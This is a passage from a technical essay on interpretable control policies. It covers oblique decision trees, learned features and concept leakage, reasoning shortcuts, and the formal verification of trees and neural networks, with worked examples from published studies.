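|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98%, 24 | 97%, 49 | 99%, 185 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 59 | 95%, 250 | 93%, 1,625 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 62 | 101%, 2,761 | 95%, 2,384 |
| Lunar Lander | 90%, 316 | 88%, 1,161 | 39%, 4,099 |
| Hopper | 89%, 720 | 86%, 850 | 17%, 4,238 |
| Half-cheetah | 78%, 3,215 | 85%, 7,500 | 47%, 6,032 |

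ORCAID's models are much smaller than ordinary trees, but oblique splits account for only part of the difference. On Pendulum, Cubist's linear formulas reduced the size from 1,625 to 250 without any oblique splits, and oblique splits then reduced it to 59. On half-cheetah, even ORCAID's model has 3,215 parts, which would take about nine hours to read at ten seconds each.

Sometimes a model with no splits is best. In another task, balancing a pendulum on a cart, Cubist earned 101% of the network's reward with a single linear formula of size 4. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues enlarged each model until it stopped getting better at imitating the network, so their main comparison uses a larger Cubist model, which earned 82%, and an ORCAID model of size 19, which earned 84%.

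The size measure also treats ordinary trees slightly differently from ORCAID's own rules. It counts every input at every leaf of an ordinary tree, although the leaf holds only a constant. In the same balancing task, which has four inputs, a tree with one test and two leaves has a size of 10, but it would have a size of 5 under the definition used for ORCAID's rules. Correcting this would not change the ranking on Pendulum because the gap there is far too large.

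A more serious problem is that the measure gives a weight in a five-way sum the same cost as a threshold on speed. One of ORCAID's smallest models controls the swimmer, a chain of links with two motorised joints. Its only test is

0.2·(first joint angle) + 0.7·(second joint angle) + 0.2·(forward velocity) − 0.6·(sideways velocity) + 0.2·(first joint's turning speed) > 0.4.

Each region then has two torque formulas. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues interpret the test by its largest positive and negative weights, and suggest that it detects a folded swimmer in its power stroke. They describe both torques as positive when the test passes, but this doesn't hold throughout the region. ORCAID scales continuous inputs to run from 0 to 1. If the second joint angle is 0.8 and every other input is 0.5, the sum is 0.56, so the test passes, but the printed formula for the first torque, which combines seven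 inputs, gives −0.74. The description may still fit the states that the swimmer usually visits. If the people who built a tree with one split can misdescribe it, a tree's small size is weak evidence that it is easy to understand.

The rules can still be useful. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored a region by reversing the sign of some inputs in ORCAID's tests, then made the network follow the mirrored rule there. This increased the network's reward in several tasks, which suggests that the network had not fully learned a symmetry of the task. They also built a tool that lets users set the state with sliders and shows which formula applies, so they can explore a model without doing the arithmetic.

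Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to act as control experts and judge interpretability beyond size. The judges scored both models in each pair from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, then chose a winner. On Mountain Car, ORCAID averaged 4.3 and the ordinary tree 2.1. ORCAID won every verdict against ordinary trees in seven of the nine tasks, but only half on Hopper and half-cheetah, where the trees also had slightly higher average scores. These results still partly reflect size, since some of the questions ask directly whether a model has too many regions or parameters. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a survey of human readers to future work, so nobody yet knows whether people would agree with the judges.

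### Sums that engineers already use

An oblique split is easiest to read when its weighted sum is a quantity its readers already understand. American bridge inspectors record what share of a steel girder is in each of four condition states, from best to worst. Engineers often combine such shares into a bridge health index and act when it falls below a threshold. California, for example, flags a bridge for major work when its index is below 70. An oblique split on the shares also compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

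Moayyedi and Yang trained a soft tree to choose between doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement. It started with 1,023 tests, and pruning reduced these to one. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares in the best and second-best states, the policy orders repair when

5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0

and maintenance otherwise. In simulation, it cost an average of 1,594 units per girder element over 200 years, including the risk of failure, against 1,541 for a neural network. In a separate comparison, it cost 1,591, while two conventional methods cost 1,759 and 2,133.

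The rule is easier to read after dividing by 5.72, which shows that the policy orders repair when s₁ is at most 0.678 + 0.116s₂. Because the shares add up to 1, the cutoff for s₁ lies between about 68% and 71%, so the policy repairs the bridge when less than roughly 70% of the girder is in the best state. Moayyedi and Yang explain the rule by comparing the two shares, and suggest that maintenance may be enough if the best state is more common than the second-best. But the rule orders repair even when 60% of the girder is in the best state and 10% is in the second-best.

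A reader also can't rely on the weights to judge which condition states matter. The formula omits the two worst states, but because the shares add up to 1, the same rule can be written as 1.84s₁ − 4.54s₂ − 3.88s₃ − 3.88s₄ ≤ 0, which gives both of them large weights. The two versions make identical decisions, but a reader who ranked the states by weight would reach different conclusions from each.

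The formula is short enough for a careful reader to find a strange case. If 69% of a girder is in the best state and the other 31% is in the second-best state, the policy orders repair. If that 31% is in the worst state instead, the policy orders only maintenance, although the girder is in worse condition. This flaw would affect few real bridges, since the Oregon data behind the simulation contain almost no girders in the worst state. It is also easy to fix. Moayyedi and Yang add a test that runs before the formula and orders rehabilitation when more than 10% of the girder is in the worst state. In simulation, this addition slightly reduced the average cost, to 1,561.

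Named inputs can also make a longer sum easier to understand. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, train programs to schedule factory jobs, each of which needs several machines in a fixed order. The program does not choose the next job directly. It chooses one of five simple rules that factories already use, such as taking the job with the shortest next operation. One example program has two conditions, and each is a weighted sum of the same five quantities, including the share of machines available. The first condition is

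1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0.

If the condition holds, the program picks the job with the most work remaining. AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST describe how evenly the program has spread the machines' loads, the jobs' remaining times and the operations' remaining times, respectively.

These programs perform well. On the largest test problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, their schedules took on average 1.02% longer than the best known, compared with 7.74% when using the best single rule for each problem and 7.06% for a neural network that chose among the same rules.

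But even with names, the sum is easy to misread. Hu and colleagues call LD, JD and ST measures of balance, but each is the difference between the largest and smallest value divided by the largest, so a high number means poor balance. They explain the condition using two of its five inputs, and say that the program tends to avoid picking the job with the most work remaining when ST is high. That is true if the other inputs stay the same. With all five at 0.5, the sum is about 0.24 and the condition holds, but raising ST to 1 lowers the sum to −0.69 and the condition no longer holds. If LD and AO are also 1 while AM and JD are 0, however, the sum is 1.15, and the program picks the job with the most work remaining even though ST is at its maximum. Hu and colleagues also train a separate program for each scheduling problem, so a factory would have new weights to interpret for each one.

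Neither team reports testing its policy on people. Moayyedi and Yang call their trees directly understandable by humans, but their evidence is that the formula is short and resembles a health index. Hu and colleagues had a language model explain the example program, and describe studies with people as a valuable next step. An engineer may well find both policies easier to use than a network. It is still unclear whether the engineer would predict the policies' decisions correctly or notice only the most prominent weights, which are the only ones covered in the published explanations.

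### How many inputs should a split have?

Designers can directly limit the number of inputs in each split. A limit of one gives an ordinary tree. With a limit of two, a reader can still draw every test as a line on a chart, and the diagonal in the unit square takes only one split. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with four or more there is no simple way to draw the test.

The programs above use softer limits. Moayyedi and Yang add a penalty to the training objective equal to a constant λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This pushes a weight towards zero unless it improves the policy enough to offset the penalty, and pruning then removes the smallest weights. Setting λ to 0.01 left the average cost of the soft bridge policy at 1,577, but 0.1 raised it to 3,754. The penalty does not guarantee any particular number of inputs. It also depends on units, because recording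 a distance in kilometres instead of metres makes the required weight, and so the penalty on it, 1,000 times larger. ORCAID's backward elimination has no fixed limit either, since it keeps any input whose removal would increase the error too much.

Hu and colleagues instead limit their programs to five inputs and a maximum depth of 4, but each condition can still use all five inputs. A limit of two inputs per split would not change the bridge policy, but it would rule out the swimmer's test and both conditions in the scheduling program. Training would then have to find a simpler policy or replace each sum with several smaller tests, which could start to turn the tree back into the staircase.

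## What if the inputs of a readable program are learned?

Limiting each test to one or two inputs is little help if a reader can't tell what an input measures. Suppose a small vehicle runs this two-line program:

```
if obstacle_near(image):
    brake()
```

Here obstacle_near is a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs true or false. It is a learned feature, meaning an input that a trained network computes rather than one that a person measures or defines. Anyone can see that the vehicle brakes when the output is true, but the program doesn't show which images make it true. If the designers trained the network in a sunny car park where every obstacle cast a shadow, it might output true for any dark patch on the ground and false for a wall on a cloudy day. The program would look the same, so a reader would probably still assume that true means something solid is close to the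 vehicle.

The function's name has no effect on the vehicle's behaviour, which would be the same if the designers renamed it f17. Evidence that the name is right has to come from outside the program, for example from a test on images that people have labelled. Even when each learned feature tests well, errors add up in a program that uses several. If ten features are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only 82% of the time.

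In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) distinguish model interpretability, which concerns the structure of a policy, from variable interpretability, which concerns whether people can understand the variables in it. Their decision trees assign unemployed people in Switzerland to support programmes. To make the assignments depend less on a sensitive attribute such as gender, they replace each input with the person's rank within their own group. If a tree then tests whether someone's rank for past earnings is above 0.5, the tree is as easy to follow as before, but a caseworker can't tell what level of earnings passes the test. Bearth and colleagues restore the meaning by converting the thresholds back into ordinary units for each group. The threshold of 0.5 becomes the group's median earnings, so each group gets its own tree.

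This works because they can convert a rank back into an amount. The obstacle_near test outputs a single yes or no for a whole image, and many different images give the same answer, so nobody can convert the test back into a readable condition on pixels.

### Designs that combine networks and rules

One common design computes a program's inputs from detected objects. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) present SCoBots, agents that play Atari games this way. An object detector turns the latest video frames into a list of objects with properties such as type, position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the VIPER algorithm distils the network into a decision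 tree, which plays the game. In *Skiing*, one path through the tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

Only the object detector supplies learned features to the finished policy. The relations are ordinary formulas, so a reader who trusts the positions can also trust the distances. The trees depend on being given these relations. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the trees got worse in six of nine games, while the neural versions clearly got worse in only one, because a network can compute distances from the positions.

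A concept bottleneck model learns its named features, called concepts, from labels. One part, g, maps an image x to a list of concepts c, and a second part, f, computes the output y from the concepts alone. Most of these models classify images. For birds, the concepts might include "black wings" and the output would be the species, whereas in a policy the output would be an action. Training minimises the error in the output plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ sets how much the concept error counts. A user can intervene by correcting a wrong concept, and f then recomputes the output. A hard bottleneck passes on only a yes or no for each concept, while a soft one passes on a probability such as 0.83 (Park, 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*).

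Logic policies choose actions using rules about objects and their relations. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) give a rule for the game *Kangaroo* that moves the player right if it is to the left of a ladder. A condition such as "left of" is called a predicate, and a function gives each predicate a truth value between 0 and 1. In two earlier systems, NUDGE and BlendRL, people wrote these functions by hand. GRAIL instead trains a small network for each spatial predicate. The network's inputs are the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, as fractions of the screen's size.

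Each of these networks has 2,305 adjustable numbers, but a person can still inspect it, because a function of two inputs can be plotted in one picture. Shindo and colleagues draw heat maps that show the truth value of "left of ladder" for every position of the player. Nobody could draw such a map for obstacle_near, whose input is an entire image.

The rules in BlendRL and GRAIL don't always determine the action alone, however, because both systems can mix them with an ordinary neural policy, giving the network a weight β and the rules 1 − β. If the rules give moving right a probability of 0.9, someone who had read only the rules would expect the player to move right most of the time. But if the network gives that move a probability of 0.1 and β is 0.8, the player moves right with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

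INSIGHT, another system for Atari games, trains a neural policy on detected objects and distils it into polynomial equations. A language model then explains the equations in words. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) doubt these explanations because the language model may be drawing on its prior knowledge of the game instead of on the equations.

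NEXUS puts the learned part in the policy's outputs instead of its inputs. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) found that rules for choosing individual button presses become too complex to read, so their rules choose between skills instead. Each skill is a neural network trained with its own reward. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, a rule might select the skill for surfacing when oxygen is low. The reader then knows which skill is active, but not which way the submarine will move next. "Go to the surface" describes what the designers rewarded, but the trained network may do something else. In one version, several rules can apply at once, and a trained network chooses among the skills they permit.

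### Concept leakage

A feature can be accurate and still mislead, because its value may contain more information than its name suggests. This is called concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network had to use the first network's two outputs to decide whether a digit was odd or even, in images that included no 4s or 5s. Half of the digits were odd. The correct value of both concepts was "no" for every image, so the second network should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time.

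The second network could do this because the concepts were soft, meaning they were probabilities rather than yes-or-no values. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the first network might give the 9 a 3% chance of being a 4 and the 0 a 0.1% chance. Both values mean "no", but a later test can tell them apart. The first network had finished training before the second began, so it was not trained to pass on information about odd and even. Its probabilities reflected how the images differed from one another. The single direction in which the images varied most was enough to predict odd or even 86% of the time, and the probability of a 4 roughly tracked an image's position along that direction.

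*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. By that measure, the digit model's leakage was 19 percentage points.

In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained both parts of the model together. The task was to predict whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck named only the first two. If both are positive the answer is yes, and if both are negative it is no. If they have different signs, the answer depends on the third quantity. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. The first two quantities have different signs in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of the pairs are ties. The best possible AUC from the true signs of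 these two quantities is therefore 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, and a network trained on them achieved this. The bottleneck model achieved 0.999, so its two named features must have carried information about the third quantity.

In a tree built on such features, a test like "the probability of a 4 is at most 2%" may have little to do with 4s. The low threshold is a clue, because a test for 4s would normally have one much nearer to 50%.

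Leakage can also make corrections lower accuracy, because replacing a feature with its true value removes the extra information. Park set concepts to their true values in a model that classifies small photographs into ten categories. Correcting 50 of its 143 concepts lowered the model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, while a hard bottleneck improved from 86.8% to 89.3%. Leakage may not explain the whole drop. The first model never used yes-or-no concepts, so each correction replaced a continuous value. The "true" values also came from another AI model rather than from people.

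Rounding each probability to yes or no is an obvious remedy. If every digit in the first experiment had less than a 50% chance of being a 4 or a 5, rounding would leave the second network with nothing to use. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that hard bottlenecks cannot leak by definition, but this depends on how leakage is defined. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as information that the soft concepts contain and the hard ones lack, which rules out leakage from hard concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can together capture a surprising amount about the data. Rounding also doesn't make a feature's yes or no correct.

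*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 named concepts for recognising bird species, a model with very little leakage was right 47.6% of the time. Another model added 500 unnamed features and was right 73.3% of the time, and its named concepts were almost as accurate as the first model's. Users could still improve its answers by correcting its concepts, provided that training had also penalised errors made with all the concepts set correctly. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts for each species.

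This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a classifier that needs to be accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that if the list of concepts is incomplete, no model can fully explain its predictions. But the output of a hard bottleneck depends only on its named concepts, so a reader who knows their values can work out what the model will do, even when it gets the bird wrong. A reader of the larger model would also need the 500 unnamed numbers, which is a serious loss for someone who has to predict or check a policy's actions.

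### Reasoning shortcuts

A program can also choose the right actions using features that don't mean what their names suggest, which is called a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a vehicle should brake if there is an obstacle ahead or the light is red, and its designers train two detectors by rewarding correct braking. If the obstacle_ahead detector responds to red lights and the light_red detector responds to obstacles, the vehicle still brakes correctly in all four combinations of the two conditions. The same is true if obstacle_ahead responds to both and light_red never responds. More training on braking can't reveal the mistake, because every action is already right.

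The mistake matters once someone relies on the names. If the detectors are swapped and an engineer adds the rule "if light_red, switch off the engine until the light changes", the vehicle will switch off its engine for obstacles and keep it running at red lights, even though the rule is sensible and the original program had never made an error.

Shindo and colleagues report similar problems in GRAIL and call them concept misalignment. In *Kangaroo*, some versions of the "left of ladder" predicate responded to a ladder on the wrong platform. "On ladder" was sometimes biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top earns a large reward. Agents using these predicates still achieved reasonable scores.

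They also warn that nothing in the learning process stops an agent from swapping "left" and "right". The reward offers some protection, though. The rule sends the player right when it is left of a ladder, so with swapped predicates the player would walk away from the ladder and lose points. A wrong meaning can persist through training only if it rarely leads to worse actions.

To keep each predicate's meaning closer to its name, GRAIL has a language model write a generic function for the predicate. During training, GRAIL compares the network's output with this function's output at 49 × 49 offsets and penalises the difference. The table shows average scores in simplified games without enemies, where the rules alone chose the actions.

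| Source of the predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote them | 3,683 | 983 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Learned from reward and the language model's functions | 3,625 | 981 |
| The language model's functions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |

In Kangaroo, a developer could tell that something was wrong from the low score of the agent whose predicates were learned from reward alone. In Seaquest, the agent with such predicates scored almost as well as the one with human-written predicates, so a developer couldn't tell from the score whether the learned predicates mean what their names say. Shindo and colleagues did not measure how accurate the predicates were, so it is unknown whether the Seaquest agent learned the right meanings.

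The last row shows that the dictionary meaning isn't always the useful one either. In Kangaroo, "left of ladder" has to mean left of the ladder and on the same platform. In Skiing, "left of flag" came to cover positions left of the flag and further up the slope, since the player has to steer before reaching it. Performance improved as the networks moved away from the generic functions. A reader who takes "left" literally would therefore misread even a successful policy, but could find the actual meaning in the heat maps.

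### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Named features have also exposed a flaw that nobody had noticed. A Pong player should move its paddle to meet the ball, but when Delfosse and colleagues followed a path through the tree of one of their agents, they found that the agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

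They tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of their agent and of ordinary neural agents fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that played properly.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the flaw by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent, which could then play both versions of the game. Kohler and colleagues found the same flaw in a short Pong program, where one of six conditions used the opponent's height. They replaced it with the ball's height by hand, without retraining. The edited program played the normal game as well as before and no longer did worse when the opponent stopped moving after each return.

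Both corrections relied on features that were already trustworthy. The ball and the opponent had separate names, and the positions under those names were almost perfectly accurate because the researchers read them from the game's memory with a tool called OCAtari. A detector trained on images might be less reliable. It could learn to locate the ball partly from the opponent's paddle, since the two are almost always at the same height. The tree would then mention only the ball, and a reader would see nothing wrong. Removing the opponent from the list of objects wouldn't help, because its position would still affect the feature named "ball".

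Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect detection by making the detector miss objects 5% of the time and shifting positions at random, typically by a few pixels. Agents still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging for performance, but the agents used neural networks, not trees, to choose actions. Random errors are also easier to cope with than those of a detector that consistently follows the wrong object.

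The list of features must also include everything the policy needs. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent can't respond to low oxygen in *Seaquest* if the list leaves out the oxygen bar. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a detector may treat the maze walls as background, although a player needs them to find a route. A learned feature that leaks could still pass such information to the policy under a different label.

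### A neural network is also a program

The vehicle's program calls one network and adds a single "if". A designer could go further and write a program whose only line returns the output of a network that chooses every action. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023), which proposes a way to score how readable a program is, points out that a neural network is itself a program in a language that allows layers and nodes, so writing a policy as a program doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret it.

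For example, three lines are enough to write a ReLU network with two layers of 64 neurons for cart-pole:

```
h1 = max(0, A·state + a)
h2 = max(0, B·h1 + b)
action = position of the largest number in C·h2 + c
```

This program is shorter than many policies that researchers call interpretable, and it has no loops or branches. But the letters A, B, C, a, b and c stand for 4,610 numbers. A person could compute an action with a calculator in a few hours and still not understand why the cart moved left.

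Restricting the language helps only if the restriction also covers the functions a program can call. If the language bans layers but allows a function such as obstacle_near, the program still uses layers inside that function. How much a reader can learn from the program then depends on how much of the decision happens inside the function. The designers could train the same kind of network to decide when to brake and call it should_brake. The line "if should_brake(image), then brake" looks just like the original program, but it doesn't show why the vehicle brakes.

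## What does a tree nobody can read still offer?

A computer can answer questions about a tree that no person could follow. An inspector might need days to search 4,096 leaves for a dangerous action, while a program can search them all in well under a second. Such a search can verify a policy, meaning it proves that the policy satisfies a formally stated property. Verification is the best reason to care about model class even when a policy is too large to read.

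### One question about a lander

Suppose a policy lands a small spacecraft using its height h in metres and its descent speed d in metres per second, which is negative when the craft is rising. An engineer asks whether there is any state within 2 metres of the ground in which the policy thrusts downward, pushing the craft towards the surface. The policy is this tree:

```
if d ≤ -0.5:      thrust down
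else if d ≤ 1:
    if h ≤ 3:     coast
    else:         thrust down
else:             thrust up
```

Two of the tree's four leaves thrust down. For each one, a solver collects the tests on the path, adds the condition h ≤ 2, and checks whether any state meets them all. No state does for the lower leaf, because it requires h > 3. The upper leaf requires only d ≤ −0.5, so the solver finds an example, such as a craft 1 metre up and rising at 1 metre per second, perhaps after a bounce. If the engineer considers this a mistake and restricts the first test to heights above 2 metres, no state meets the conditions for either leaf, which proves that the tree never thrusts down at or below 2 metres.

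The method works the same way on a large tree. For a full tree of depth 12, the solver examines 12 tests for each leaf, or at most 49,152 in all. If each test uses one input, the solver only has to track the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each input and check whether they cross. Oblique tests, whose weighted sums are hard for people to follow, need a linear program for each leaf, which a computer can also solve efficiently.

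Solvers can also find where two models disagree or check whether they are equivalent, as Vasic and colleagues suggest. For two trees with 1,000 leaves each, a solver can check each of the million pairs of leaves for a state that reaches both. An engineer could use this to find every change in behaviour after retraining a tree, without understanding either version.

The lander question is harder for a neural network, because each ReLU can be on or off and the combinations multiply. Many verifiers calculate bounds instead of listing every combination. Suppose a network's output is a − b, where the neurons a and b both equal an input x between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, but bounding each neuron separately shows only that the output lies between −1 and 1. To prove that the output stays below 0.3, the verifier can split the range of x into quarters, since the separate bounds then limit the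 output to at most 0.25 in each quarter. Splitting eight inputs into quarters would give 65,536 pieces. Modern verifiers track how neurons depend on the inputs, which solves this example immediately, and split only where they need to. The general problem is still NP-hard (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*).

### What VIPER's trees made provable

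Bastani and colleagues checked several kinds of property, mostly on trees from VIPER.

| Property | Tree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong: how far a state can shift before the action changes | 769 nodes | under 3 seconds per state |
| The same, for a tree trained with DAgger | 7,967 nodes | 36 to 40 seconds per state |
| Simplified Pong: the policy never loses | 31 nodes | under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right: the pole stays up for ten steps | 3 nodes | 1.5 seconds |
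| Cart-pole: the system settles at its target | 3 nodes, with linear formulas in the leaves | 3.9 seconds |

The first property, robustness, is the largest ε such that changing every input of a given state by up to ε leaves the action the same. The program finds the nearest state that reaches each leaf with a different action, and ε is the shortest of these distances. At five random Pong states, ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Bastani and colleagues also trained a separate network and checked it with Reluplex, then a leading network verifier. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Its results were precise to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

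In simplified Pong, a ball bounces around a box and the paddle guards the bottom edge. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps, which, applied repeatedly, covers a game of any length. The tree had played perfectly in ordinary games, but the solver found that if the ball starts near the side, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Adding a test at the top of the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed this, and they proved that with either change the policy never loses. The original network did not fail in this case, so the fault was specific to the tree. A proof about a distilled tree also does not carry over to the network.

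These results only partly support the case for unreadable trees. All the proofs about behaviour over time concern trees of at most 31 nodes, which a person could read. For the two large trees, Bastani and colleagues checked only single decisions near five states. Proofs over time are harder because the cases multiply at each step. A 31-node tree has 16 leaves, so 40 steps allow 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, sequences of leaves. The 769-node tree would allow about 10¹⁰³. A solver can rule out many sequences at once, but a tree's structure no longer guarantees a quick answer.

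Proving how a tree behaves over time also requires a model of its environment. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that their tree never loses. The cart-pole proof uses a linear approximation of the physics and covers ten steps of a 200-step episode.

### Which questions are easy for which models?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares trees, perceptrons (single weighted sums with a threshold) and ReLU networks by how hard it is to answer questions about one decision. It assumes that every input and output is 0 or 1.

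| Question | Tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs sufficient for the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give output 1? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

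An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. The class coNP is defined like NP but with proofs for no answers, #P covers counting problems, and researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than NP.

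The tree that brakes for an obstacle or a red light shows why the first question is easy. A program works upwards from the leaves, counting the input changes needed to reach a different action. A leaf with a different action counts as 0, and a leaf with the same action is ruled out. At each test, the program either keeps the input or changes it, which adds 1, and chooses whichever gives the lower total. With an obstacle ahead and a red light, the total is 1 at the light test and 2 at the obstacle test, so both inputs must change before the vehicle drives on.

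Counting the states that lead to a decision is also easy for trees. If no path tests the same input twice, a leaf reached after t tests covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ of the 2ⁿ possible states. In the braking tree, the obstacle leaf covers two states and the red-light leaf one, so the vehicle brakes in three of the four. No such shortcut is known for a perceptron's weighted sum, although Barceló and colleagues show that a program can approximate the count efficiently. Perceptrons are easier than trees when the task is to find a shortest sufficient reason, because a program can keep the inputs that contribute most to the decision.

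The third question is hard even for an ordinary decision tree. Barceló and colleagues prove this by translating a known NP-complete problem into it. That problem is to choose at most k points in a network of arrows so that every other point has an arrow from a chosen one. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that even if a reason only has to guarantee the decision with a fixed probability, such as 90%, there is no polynomial-time method for finding the shortest one unless P = NP. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximating the length of the shortest reason is hard, under a slightly stronger assumption. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a language for asking questions about classifiers, uses the result for trees to study how hard it is to check whether a given explanation is the shortest.

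The NP-hardness of finding shortest reasons may matter less in practice than it seems, because it concerns the worst cases. Marques-Silva points out that solvers often deal with NP-hard problems quickly. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives an algorithm for this problem and includes experiments on trees learned from public datasets. Izza and colleagues showed that a reason with nothing superfluous in it, which need not be the shortest, can be found in polynomial time.

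A more serious limitation is that the comparison measures work relative to the size of the model, and a tree can be far larger than a network that does the same job. To decide whether an odd number of 20 switches are on, a tree must test every switch on every path, so it needs 2²⁰ (1,048,576) leaves. A ReLU network needs only 20 neurons in one layer. Even if the work is small relative to the tree's size, it may still be more than the network requires.

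Barceló and colleagues call a model class more interpretable if these questions are easier to answer, but they don't claim this is the right definition, and they acknowledge that most definitions refer to people. Their results show what a computer can work out from a model. An answer such as "these 40 inputs are sufficient" could take a fraction of a second to compute and still mean nothing to the person who asked.

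### Network verifiers have improved

The Reluplex comparison is from 2018 and is now a poor guide to small networks. A standard test uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The 186 questions in this test originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition allows six hours for the whole set, or about 116 seconds per question. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

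Verifiers can also prove some properties of how networks behave over time. When Bastani and colleagues proved that their cart-pole tree was stable, the only method they knew for networks was to search the states exhaustively. In 2026, two tools answered all 80 questions about the stability of a network that flies a simulated quadrotor. None of the others answered more than nine, so this ability isn't yet widespread.

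Larger networks are still difficult to verify. The 2026 competition included 60 deliberately hard questions about whether tiny changes to an image could alter a network's classification, and the best tool answered 38. Marzari and colleagues describe checks on single decisions as the most mature kind of verification for policies, while transformers (the architecture behind modern language models) and policies with memory remain open problems. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) avoids some of the difficulty by training the controller together with a mathematical certificate for its behaviour.

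Trees still have an advantage when someone wants every unsafe state instead of one example, because a solver can list them in a single pass over the leaves. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds for a network on a collision-avoidance task. A faster method found about 91% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds on the same task, but only 75% in 85 seconds for a network that plays Lunar Lander.

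A tree's verifier is also easier to trust. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 network verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a tool that reports that none exists usually supplies nothing others can check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs. Ladner and colleagues add that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers. A tree that compares single inputs with thresholds does no arithmetic that could introduce rounding errors, and its verifier can be short enough for a person to review.

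### When the tree's inputs come from a network

Much of this advantage disappears if the tree uses learned features. Suppose a network estimates the lander's height from camera images. A solver can still prove that the policy never thrusts down when the estimated height is at most 2 metres. But if the network estimates 10 metres when the lander is 1 metre up, the policy could drive it into the ground without violating the proved property.

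Proving something about the real height would require the solver to analyse the image network too, and someone would have to define every image the camera could take near the ground. One workaround in the competition involves a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The designers connected the controller to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the conditions. This let them state properties in terms of position. Nine tools answered all 60 questions in 2026, but those proofs cover only images the second network can generate.

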